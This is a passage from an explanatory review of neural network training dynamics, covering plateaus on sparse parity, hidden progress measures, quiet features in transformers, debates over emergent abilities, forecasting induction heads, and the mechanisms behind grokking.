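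A last example from Barak and colleagues compares two ways of training a network toward the same solution, which has the same depth and takes the same work to run in both cases. The network has two hidden layers whose units square their weighted sums. The first hidden layer can form products of two inputs, and the second can multiply two of those products to compute the parity of four inputs. When the first layer is trained alone to predict the label, its average gradient is exactly zero, because no combination of pairwise products correlates with a product of four signs. Training both layers together removes this obstacle, since the second layer supplies the missing factors in the first layer's gradient. In small experiments, networks trained this way learned the task in every run.

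## What measurements show during the plateau

The theory of sparse parity predicts that the relevant weights grow throughout the plateau, but its theorems cover only idealised networks. In an ordinary network, noise could be a simpler explanation for the long plateau and sudden drop in error. Small batches make the gradient noisy, so the weights might wander until they happen to land on the hidden set. There would then be no gradual progress to measure during the plateau, and its length would depend on chance.

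### Testing for blind search

Barak and colleagues first checked that the pattern did not depend on one design. They combined 15 network designs with lists of 10, 20 or 30 signs, hidden sets of two, three or four, eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three ways of drawing the starting weights and three loss functions. In every combination, with at least one of the four step sizes they tried, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Three more designs, including a transformer, needed batches of at least 16.

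Networks also learned faster when the hidden set was smaller, although nothing in their starting weights favoured small sets. A blind search through all subsets of 30 inputs would have about a billion candidates regardless of the hidden set's size. A search restricted to sets of the right size is harder to rule out, because its running time grows with n and k in much the same way as the networks' training time.

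The distribution of success times helps distinguish random guessing from gradual progress. Suppose a program guesses a random set of three inputs out of 50 at each step. Each guess has a 1 in 19,600 chance of being right, so the first step is the single most likely time to succeed. In a million runs, about 51 would succeed on the first step, and nearly 10 per cent would finish within a tenth of the average time. When Barak and colleagues trained a million networks, none succeeded near the start or in far less than the median time, though some took far longer.

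They then trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights, with different random examples each time. Networks that shared starting weights had similar loss curves and success times, while those with different starting weights differed much more. The starting weights therefore largely determine how long a network will take. If the noise in the batches drove the search, changing the examples should have mattered more.

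Barak and colleagues also varied network width from one neuron to three million, with a thousand runs per setting, and found that the time to success stopped improving in large networks. If each neuron had an independent chance of finding the solution by luck, ten times as many neurons would have cut the wait to about a tenth. Extra neurons mainly made exceptionally slow runs rarer. These results fit a process that has to accumulate a signal over many steps.

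On small problems, training time grew as a fixed power of n, but on larger ones the exponent increased, which would not happen in a random search through sets of k inputs. Ordinary training therefore falls short of the ideal procedure in Barak and colleagues' theorems. They hypothesize that the weights drift during a long run, so that later gradients no longer carry quite the same signal as the first one.

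### Separating drift from wandering

A *progress measure* is a quantity computed from weights or activations that rises before the visible improvement. Barak and colleagues define it more broadly, as any function of the training state that helps predict how much longer training will take. Only a memoryless process has no such measure. For example, if someone rolls a die until it shows a six, the expected number of remaining rolls is the same after a hundred failures as before the first roll.

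Their own measure is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

ρ(t) = max over i of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|

The idea is that at each step a relevant weight receives a small push in a constant direction, plus random jitter. The jitter mostly cancels out, so the distance it moves the weight grows only as the square root of the number of steps, while the distance from the push grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose the jitter is 1 unit per step and the push is 0.01. After 100 steps, the jitter typically moves the weight 10 units and the push moves it 1. After 10,000 steps, each moves it 100 units, and after 40,000, the push moves it 400 and the jitter 200. This assumes that the push stays the same as the weights change, which is only roughly true.

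Weight movement alone is weak evidence of learning, since weights also move when there is nothing to learn. Barak and colleagues therefore trained a network on random labels for comparison. On sparse parity, the measure grew in a way that random movement could not explain, while loss and accuracy were still flat. Plots of the individual weights show that the improvement comes late because the loss falls only once the relevant weights have grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

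The two wide networks that had no plateau fit this account, because their gradual progress was visible in the error itself. They used units that raise their input to the power k, and their error fell faster when Barak and colleagues increased the width or the batch size. Nobody has explained why progress is visible in the error with these units but not in ReLU networks, which had plateaus at every batch size.

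### Intermediate results inside transformers

Weight movement shows that something is growing but not what it computes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would produce. They trained transformers on ten tasks: binary addition and multiplication, a two-stage majority vote, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, choosing non-overlapping activities from a timetable, and five graph problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points. No network saw any training example more than once, so memorisation could not have caused the plateau.

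In one study, researchers searched over network sizes and training settings and kept the best network for each amount of computing power. On six tasks, loss improved little or not at all as computing power increased, then fell steeply. Similar transitions appeared within single training runs. The largest-sum problem had no plateau with lists of 8 numbers but had one with longer lists.

Naidu and colleagues examined the network's activations with *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a variable by taking a weighted sum of the activations. For the addition task, for example, they fitted one probe to predict the carry bit, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column overflows. They fitted the probes on 10,000 examples that the network had not trained on, tested them on another 1,000, and compared the results with those from probes on a network with random weights.

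The carry became readable while the loss was still nearly flat, as did the carry in multiplication, the queue of points waiting to be explored in breadth-first search, and, in the largest-sum problem, whether the previous number was negative. Naidu and colleagues call these *quiet features*. They use *loud features* for variables that became readable only during or after the fall in loss.

One explanation is that these tasks are nearly all-or-nothing, so a few correct intermediate results barely improve the output. For example, ignoring carries beats guessing in decimal addition, but in binary addition it gives the right digit only about half the time beyond the first few columns, which is no better than guessing.

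To check whether the networks used these variables, Naidu and colleagues changed the internal state, a simple version of the intervention that *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) calls for. If x is the list of activations at some layer, and the probe computes w·x + b, they replaced x with

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) · w

This is the smallest change that makes the probe assign equal probability to 0 and 1. The table lists the loss before this change, after it, and after removing a random direction instead.

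| Task | Variable removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.046 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of first number | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of first number | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.789 | 0.00004 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
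| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

In 16-bit addition, removing the carry direction that the probe found multiplies the loss by about 40 million, but only because the loss was almost zero to begin with. The resulting loss of 0.031 still corresponds to a typical probability of 97 per cent on the correct symbol, whereas guessing every bit would give a loss of about 0.69. The network evidently uses this direction, but it must also have the carry, or some substitute for it, elsewhere. The near-zero starting losses also mean that these networks had already mastered addition, so the experiment shows that the finished algorithm uses the carry but does not show whether the carry did anything during the plateau.

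### Findings that do not fit a simple build-up

Removing the next bit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition or 16-bit multiplication, but in 32-bit addition it made the network worse than guessing. The network must need this bit to add correctly, so the removals that had no effect probably left another copy intact. Whether the bit counts as a quiet feature is also uncertain, because Naidu and colleagues include it among the quiet features in their removal tests but plot it among the loud ones elsewhere.

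Many quiet features then became harder to read in the networks trained with the most computing power. A preference for less computation could explain the change if these networks had found a shorter way to compute the answer. But a linear probe can detect a variable only if a weighted sum can recover it from the network, so the networks may have started to store the same information differently. Naidu and colleagues mention this possibility but did not investigate it further.

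Networks did not always learn variables in the order the algorithm computes them. Some pairs appeared at the same time even though one variable depends on the other, as the queue in breadth-first search depends on the lists of neighbouring points. Networks also usually learned variables at early positions in the sequence first in arithmetic, and those at late positions first in breadth-first search. A network may be using a different algorithm from the textbook one. Gradient descent also trains all layers at once, so later layers can guide earlier ones, as they did in the two-layer network that learned the parity of four inputs.

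### Whether the metric creates the jump

A sudden improvement can also come from the way researchers keep score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this case about abilities that appear abruptly as language models get larger. Suppose a model gets each symbol of an answer right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L symbols are right. If errors are independent,

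accuracy ≈ p^L.

For a ten-symbol answer, raising p, the chance of getting each symbol right, from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts whole-answer accuracy from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent, and raising it to 0.9 lifts accuracy to 35 per cent. So when p rises steadily, a chart of whole-answer accuracy shows a long flat stretch and then a jump.

When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by counting wrong symbols instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that an earlier researcher had marked as emergent depended on one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

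*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the task. An example is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, where lower is better. On questions with four equally common answers, a model that always gives the same answer with certainty averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still improve discontinuously under smoother metrics.

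The evidence for plateaus on sparse parity holds however this dispute is resolved. Schaeffer and colleagues start from a loss that falls smoothly and attribute the jump to the score that researchers compute from it. On sparse parity the loss itself is flat, and the answer is a single sign, so a correct answer does not require getting several symbols right at once. Naidu and colleagues also measured loss rather than accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

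The two cases are still similar in that several quantities improve gradually while their product stays small, as with the k weighted sums that a disjoint-PolyNet multiplies together. But scoring whole answers multiplies the probabilities after training, so it has no effect on the network. In sparse parity, the multiplication is part of the task, so it also weakens the gradient. A different metric could reveal the hidden progress, but it would not make the network learn any sooner.

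### Measures chosen with hindsight

Researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished network and then apply it to earlier stages of training, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. With enough freedom in choosing the measure, they could always find one that rises towards the final solution. Barak and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that works through a fixed list of candidate sets. The number of sets tried predicts when the program will finish, even though each failure only rules out one set. Barak and colleagues therefore offer their own measure only as evidence against memoryless search.

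The comparison with random labels partly addresses this objection, as does the fact that the largest weight movement can be computed without knowing the hidden set. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports other measures that reveal hidden progress on parity and arithmetic tasks without using the structure of the solution, though these measures are harder to interpret.

Such measures do not always rise before a jump. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to judge whether two whole numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd). In one run, the network had memorised its training examples by epoch 375 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) but reached 95 per cent test accuracy only around epoch 9,600. Lin and Wang applied two kinds of established progress measure to four runs. Weight movement levelled off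 early, and the part of the output that followed the correct rule began to help only about 50 epochs before the test loss fell.

Lin and Wang nevertheless detected an earlier change by altering weight decay during training. They raised or lowered it for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Before about epoch 5,000 in the same run, the size of the alteration had no consistent relation to the change in timing. After that, larger increases brought generalisation forward and larger decreases delayed it, although test accuracy was still at chance. So a flat progress measure does not prove that a network has stopped changing in relevant ways.

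### Predicting the jump in advance

Researchers can answer the charge of hindsight much better if they fix a forecast before training begins. Some recent work partly meets this standard. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured how far apart a network places examples with different answers, relative to the spread among examples with the same answer. He set the alarm threshold on one run and kept it for the others. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95 per cent. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, compared the weights after training on batch A and then batch B with the weights after the reverse order. The difference rose before generalisation in every run where he could detect its onset. At slow learning rates, however, it rose after only 3 to 10 per cent of the wait for generalisation,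 so it gives little indication of when generalisation will occur.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when networks would acquire *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After seeing "A B" and later another "A", a network with this ability predicts "B". In small transformers, induction depends on two attention heads, the components that pass information between positions. The *previous-token head* makes information about each symbol available at the next position, and the other head uses that information to find what followed the earlier "A".

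Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the previous-token head passed a set strength. The networks acquired induction in almost exactly the order in which their previous-token heads formed. A threshold on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but it gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the start of the jump.

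He then applied the rule, unchanged, to new networks. The jump fell within its 300-step forecast window in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language. In ten networks trained on data without repetition, the head never reached the threshold. Like the random labels on sparse parity, this control suggests that the early component grows because it contributes to the eventual solution.

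Howe also looked for cases where his rule would fail. He built a language in which information about the previous symbol was useful in itself, and the head then formed in all ten networks that he had prevented from learning induction, which caused false alarms. He removed these by also requiring an early sign of induction in the network's behaviour. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump, so he replaced the fixed delay with a proportion. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84 per cent of the way to the jump, and a version of this rule fixed beforehand succeeded in all five runs at a new learning rate. An alarm at step 5,000 would put the jump at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800.

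These forecasts cover one ability in small models, and they rely on earlier research that had identified the previous-token head. Howe's tests on grokking show how much these limits matter. In one collection of algorithmic runs, no method could keep false alarms below 5 per cent, because networks that never generalised gave stronger signs of progress than the successful ones did before their jump. A network that has partly developed a solution may therefore never complete it.

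### Hidden growth and running cost

Naidu and colleagues' networks developed the carry computation before the rest of the algorithm was ready. A strong bias in training toward solutions that use less computation should have prevented this, because a partly formed circuit uses units and operations but does little to lower the loss. Training could still have a weaker bias of this kind, since none of these experiments varied how much computation a circuit uses to see whether its growth rate changed.

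The networks also had no other solution that worked equally well with less computation. Always answering +1 is wrong half the time on sparse parity, and the plateau losses in Naidu and colleagues' tasks show that the early rules there were also inadequate. The general algorithm's lower loss was enough for training to complete it, however much computation it took to run. Grokking comes closer to a comparison between two working solutions, because the network already has a memorised solution that fits every training example before the general algorithm replaces it.

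## How grokking replaces a memorised solution with a general one

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the phenomenon in small transformers trained to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables, such as the table for division modulo 97. Numbers modulo 97 wrap around after 96, like hours on a clock, so 98 is the same as 1. Dividing x by y gives the number that produces x when multiplied by y, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 49 comes after 48.

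The transformer had two layers and trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half hardly improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become almost perfect. The loss on that half rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of a table of permutations of five objects, removing one more percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent makes generalising take five to eight times as long, while the time to memorise the training set barely changes. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training budget, even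 with 95 per cent of the entries.

The memorised answers are already right on every training example, so something other than training errors must cause the network to replace them.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what replaces the memorised answers by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The model memorised these pairs quickly and generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

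The finished network adds numbers by turning them into angles. Its first set of weights converts the number a into the cosine and sine of w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. With k = 1, each number is a position on an ordinary clock face with 113 hours. With k = 14, each step of one hour moves the hand 14 places. The middle of the network then combines the angles of a and b with identities from school trigonometry:

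cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c in proportion to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is largest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the correct sum. The wrap from 112 back to 0 needs no special handling, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

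A single frequency separates the answers poorly. On this clock, 100 + 20 = 7. With k = 1, the correct answer, 7, scores 1 and its neighbour, 8, scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal strength, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2, because all five waves peak together only at the correct answer.

Interventions confirmed that the network relies on this method. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. The same algorithm probably applies to Power and colleagues' tables too. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so a network can multiply by adding exponents and divide by subtracting them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that transformers trained on modular multiplication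 convert numbers to exponents in this way, then add the exponents by the wave method.

### The circuit forms before the jump

Knowing the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of the network's behaviour came from them throughout training. Their *restricted loss* is the loss when only those five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the general circuit improves. Their *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when only those five are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general circuit for answers it had memorised.

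These measures divide the run into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorises. The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, which means the key frequencies contribute nothing. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit forms. The training and test losses stay flat, but the restricted loss begins to fall and the excluded loss rises. The last phase, which Nanda and colleagues call *cleanup*, runs from epoch 9,400 to about 14,000. The memorised component disappears and the test loss suddenly drops.

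The jump in test accuracy therefore comes at the end of the process. For thousands of epochs the network contains both a growing general circuit and a store of memorised answers, and the memorised answers still distort its scores on unseen pairs. Like most progress measures, these measures depend on knowing the finished solution, but the excluded loss also shows that the network is changing how it answers questions it already answers correctly.

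The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay drives both phases, since the general circuit produces the same answers with smaller weights. With less weight decay, their networks took much longer to generalise, and without any regularisation (weight decay or another constraint that discourages overfitting) they did not generalise at all. Both explanations therefore apply to the delay in their networks. The circuit takes thousands of epochs to build because of search difficulty, and the network keeps building it after memorising the training data because of a lasting preference for small weights.

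### From a thousand neurons to six or eight

Sparse parity allows a more exact comparison of the two solutions, because the smallest circuits for it are known. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) used lists of 40 signs, with a hidden set of three determining the label. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples, using weight decay. They did this with five random seeds, and all five networks grokked.

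Merrill and colleagues measured how many neurons each network needed by deleting those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a dense subnetwork that included a large share of the hidden layer. At the jump, the number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude. Three of the five networks ended up needing 6 neurons, and the other two needed 8.

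Until shortly before the jump, the small group of neurons that would eventually dominate the network had weights about the same size on average as those of the other neurons. Their weights then grew rapidly while most of the rest decayed towards zero. From then on, this group alone could reproduce the whole network's test predictions, and the remaining neurons became worse at doing so.

The final sizes suggest how the circuit works. Three signs can occur in eight combinations, so eight neurons can each detect one combination and push the output toward its product. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. They infer from these counts that their networks learned something similar but, unlike Nanda and colleagues, they did not trace the computation neuron by neuron.

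A circuit of four neurons also exists, and none of the five networks found it. It uses only X, the sum of the three relevant signs, and one of its four neurons has a constant output of 1:

output = 1 + 2·σ(X − 1) − σ(X + 1) − σ(−X − 1)

Here σ is the ReLU function. For X = 3, 1, −1 and −3, the outputs are correctly +1, −1, +1 and −1. So although training discards hundreds of neurons, it does not simply select the circuit with the fewest.

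Weight norm may explain why it stopped at six or eight neurons. An eight-neuron circuit that gives outputs of ±1 can have a sum of squared weights, including biases, as low as 16. The four-neuron circuit above needs 18, and a variant with σ(1 − X) in place of the constant neuron also reaches 16. Weight decay would therefore not favour four neurons over eight. A preference for fewer active units would have, though the networks could also have missed the four-neuron circuits because they were hard to find.

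The early solution sometimes goes beyond a pure lookup table. When Merrill and colleagues repeated Power and colleagues' experiment with addition, test accuracy was above chance long before the jump. It matched the share of test questions that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result, so the network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a. On division, where order matters, accuracy before the jump was close to zero.

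### How weight size sets the delay

If weight decay causes the replacement, its strength should determine the timing. Most current software multiplies the weight decay λ by the step size η, so each step shrinks a weight by a fraction ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight that receives no gradient takes about 700 steps to halve, and with λ = 0.1 it takes about 7,000. Kim (2026) derives the timing exactly for linear models in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*. In these models, some combinations of weights don't affect predictions on the training examples but spoil predictions on new ones. Only weight decay can remove them, so the delay before the model generalises is proportional to 1/(ηλ). Kim measured the same relationship on modular addition.

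According to an older theory, the size of the weights itself determines whether a network generalises. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue in *Omnigrok* that networks can fit the training data at any sufficiently large weight norm but generalise well only within a limited range of norms. A network that starts above that range memorises first and generalises once its weights have shrunk enough.

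Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by controlling the norm. For a given task and strength of weight decay, networks left alone generalised at nearly the same norm every time, within 1 to 2 per cent. But when the experimenters rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm constant, the networks generalised at whatever norm was held, from 15 per cent below the usual value to 15 per cent above. The choice of norm changed only the timing, with each increase of 10 per cent of the usual norm roughly doubling the wait. Rescaling the weights just once had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its normal course.

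So grokking does not require the weights to shrink to a particular size. A preference for parameter efficiency fits this result better than shrinkage alone. With the total norm fixed, a network can still reduce its loss by moving weight from the memorised answers to a circuit that gives more confident outputs for the same weight. However, normalisation layers changed the effect, and the link between larger norms and longer delays held only partly on sparse parity.

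### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can grok without weight decay, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network memorised first and generalised later, while its weight norm rose throughout.

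Their explanation concerns the network's *features*, the intermediate quantities that it computes from the input. In a very wide network, or one whose output is multiplied by a large number, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data. The features then stay almost as they were at the random start, and training only changes how the network combines them. Researchers call this *lazy* training. In symbols, the network behaves as

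f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ is the list of starting weights and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. Random features can often fit a small training set without capturing the rule behind it. In *rich* training, the features themselves change to suit the task. On this account, grokking occurs when a network first fits the data lazily and only later learns useful features.

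Kumar and colleagues show the mechanism in a task where the target is the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. At the start, the network's features are mostly linear, so it approximates a curved function with straight lines. This fits the training examples but raises the test loss. With fixed features, the network would need about D² examples to generalise, but with learned features it needs only about D. If D is 100, that is on the order of 10,000 examples against 100. When the number of examples is between these two amounts, the network has enough data to generalise, but only after its features have changed.

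A larger output scale α makes training lazier and lengthens the delay, and a small enough α removes grokking altogether. The delay also grows when the starting features are poorly suited to the target. Both factors affect how long the network needs to find good features, so the delay in these experiments comes from the difficulty of finding them. Training includes no penalty on computation or weight size, and the rising weight norm rules out a simple preference for small weights as the cause.

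Researchers dispute how far this extends to transformers. Kumar and colleagues report that changing α also lengthens or removes the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, object that the method for varying α also divides the step size by α², which keeps the weight updates comparable only for plain gradient descent with squared error. Transformers usually train with AdamW, which already divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. Setting α to 0.15 under this rule therefore makes the steps about 44 times larger and strengthens weight decay by the same factor. When Singh and colleagues kept the step size fixed, larger α instead gave faster generalisation. They also found that the transformer's features changed continuously during training, with no lazy stage.

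Grokking also doesn't always require features that change. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) likewise distinguishes delays in models with fixed features from feature learning. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, grokking occurs without weight decay, though weight decay may change the delay or even stop the model from reaching a given test accuracy.

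### Rounding errors and loss spikes

Nanda and colleagues' networks needed regularisation and Kumar and colleagues' did not, partly because of the loss function. Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network used squared error, which is lowest when the score equals the target and penalises a score above it as much as one below it. Classification networks more often use *cross-entropy*, which depends on the probability given to the right answer and keeps falling slightly as the scores grow.

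Once a network has memorised its training set, it can lower the cross-entropy without changing any of its answers by scaling up all its scores by the same factor. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that most of the gradient soon points in this direction. The scores grow until ordinary computer arithmetic is too imprecise to calculate the loss. In the standard 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about one eight-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. When the right answer's score leads the others by about 16, the computed loss is exactly zero, the gradient for the right answer vanishes, and learning stops.

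To test whether this error prevents grokking, Prieto and colleagues replaced the formula that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Networks that had stayed at chance on the test set now generalised without weight decay on both modular addition and sparse parity, and their weight norms increased. They also tried removing the part of the gradient that only rescales the weights, and the networks generalised without first overfitting.

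On this reading, the network is slow to find the general solution because the gradient mostly enlarges the scores and does little to improve the solution. Weight decay may keep the search going by opposing the growth of the scores, so the need for it in some experiments does not prove that a preference for small weights selects the general circuit.

Cross-entropy itself could still favour the general solution. In many networks, gradient descent on this loss slowly increases the *margin*, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, relative to the size of the weights. A large margin is close to parameter efficiency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts a proof that the wave solution to modular addition has the largest possible margin. But the effect is extremely weak. One theoretical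 estimate is that plain gradient descent on cross-entropy, without weight decay, would take around 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok.

That estimate makes Power and colleagues' best-known run puzzling, because they switched off weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the same task, division modulo 97, also without weight decay. Their training loss spiked repeatedly, and test accuracy jumped with each spike, reaching 100 per cent after 500,000 steps.

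The spikes come from rounding. When the gradient for the right answer rounds to zero, those for the wrong answers remain slightly above it, and the imbalance pushes the last layer and its inputs apart at an exponential rate. Eventually the lead of some right answers shrinks enough that their gradient is no longer rounded to zero. By then the optimiser has adapted to tiny gradients, so it takes a step dozens of times too large, and the network's accuracy falls to chance. Calculating the loss with 64-bit precision removed the spikes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes help by moving the network to a new region, where it can resume learning. If so, Power and colleagues' million-step delay may have depended on spikes that happened to restart stalled training, though nobody has shown this for the original run.

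### Which solution the network finds first

Grokking also depends on how quickly the network memorises. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, separately measured how long two-layer transformers of many widths took to generalise and to memorise. They defined generalising time as the number of epochs until accuracy on unseen modular divisions reached 99 per cent. To measure memorising time, they replaced the answers with random labels, which a network can only learn by heart, and counted the epochs needed to fit them.

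They first compared how much a network can store with the size of the training set. For division modulo 113, the training set was half of the table, which contains about 43,000 bits if one treats every answer as random. Their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so about 55,000 weights should be enough to memorise it. Somewhat larger networks still generalised immediately rather than grokking, even though they had room for the whole training set.

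Larger networks both memorised and generalised faster, but the time to memorise fell more steeply with size. Generalising was quicker than memorising in small networks, so no delay appeared, but slower in large ones, which memorised first and then had to replace that solution. Across ten tables of different sizes, the network size at which the two times were equal was used to predict where grokking would begin. It ranked the tables almost perfectly, although grokking usually began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. Extrapolating the trends suggested that no network size would grok consistently on tables larger than about 168. In later tests, no network size showed a delay in all ten runs on tables of size 193, 197 or 199, although a few did at 173, 181 and 191.

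These results suggest that search difficulty determines which solution appears first. A small network and a large one may both end with a general solution, but only the large one shows a delay, because it finds the memorised solution sooner. However, Song and Ye's measure of generalisation time is imperfect because a network may also be memorising during that period.

Singh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of nearly equal size on Nanda and colleagues' task. They varied the position of *layer normalisation*, an operation that rescales a list of activations to a standard average and spread. The network generalised fastest with normalisation just before the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Normalising the inputs to the attention part helped only slightly. When they normalised only the inputs that determine where attention goes, the network did not generalise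 within 10,000 epochs.

Generalisation seems to come late because the network has a shortcut for memorising. Without normalisation, the feed-forward part relies on the overall size of its inputs as well as their pattern. Singh and colleagues removed the size information during training, only to measure its effect, and the training loss rose sharply while the network was memorising. The effect shrank when the network generalised. Normalisation removes this shortcut. Larger step sizes and stronger weight decay also made the network generalise earlier.

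The four main normalisation placements they compared, including no normalisation, all led to the same kind of wave-based solution. Running it therefore took almost the same amount of computation in each case, but the delay varied widely. A preference for less computation does not predict that difference. These runs used weight decay, so they do not rule out a preference for small weights, but they show that how training reaches a solution can change the delay even when the solution stays much the same.

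### The late solution is often the cheaper one

The two tasks also allow a direct comparison of the memorised solution with the general one on each of the four costs.

| Cost of the general solution | Modular addition, 30 per cent of pairs | Sparse parity, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | No clear difference: both fit in one transformer layer | No clear difference: both fit in one hidden layer |
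| Total work | Unclear: most neurons remain in use | Much lower: 6 or 8 active neurons instead of hundreds |
| Weight norm | Lower with weight decay, but can rise without it | With weight decay, most neurons shrink and a few grow |
| Description length | About 22 bits plus the formula, instead of 26,000 | About 13 bits plus the formula, instead of 1,000 |

The description lengths are those of the shortest program for each solution, because a real network's weights contain far more detail than either solution needs. Memorising 30 per cent of the addition table means storing about 3,800 answers of nearly seven bits each. The wave method requires specifying five frequencies out of 56, and sparse parity requires specifying three inputs out of 40.

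In grokking, the early solution is a large collection of separate answers, and the late one is often more compact. The reverse was true in the example of addition with carries, where the early heuristic took less computation than the general algorithm. On sparse parity, a steady preference for fewer active neurons would have made the general solution appear earlier, so it cannot have caused the delay. A preference for small weights or short descriptions would also favour the late solution. Such a preference can help explain why the network later switches to the general solution, but the network memorises first because training reaches the memorised answers sooner.

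A network's use of several resources can fall together during grokking, so watching a network grok does not show which of these reductions training responds to. The theory of *circuit efficiency* attributes grokking to parameter efficiency, and predicts that a network can return to memorising when the balance between the memorising and general circuits shifts. Testing the role of serial depth requires a different kind of task, because a network with one layer cannot replace a shallow solution with a deeper one. In two-hop reasoning, a network must look up one fact and use the result to look up another, so the general solution needs more consecutive steps than a memorised answer.

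## Which solution survives once a network has both

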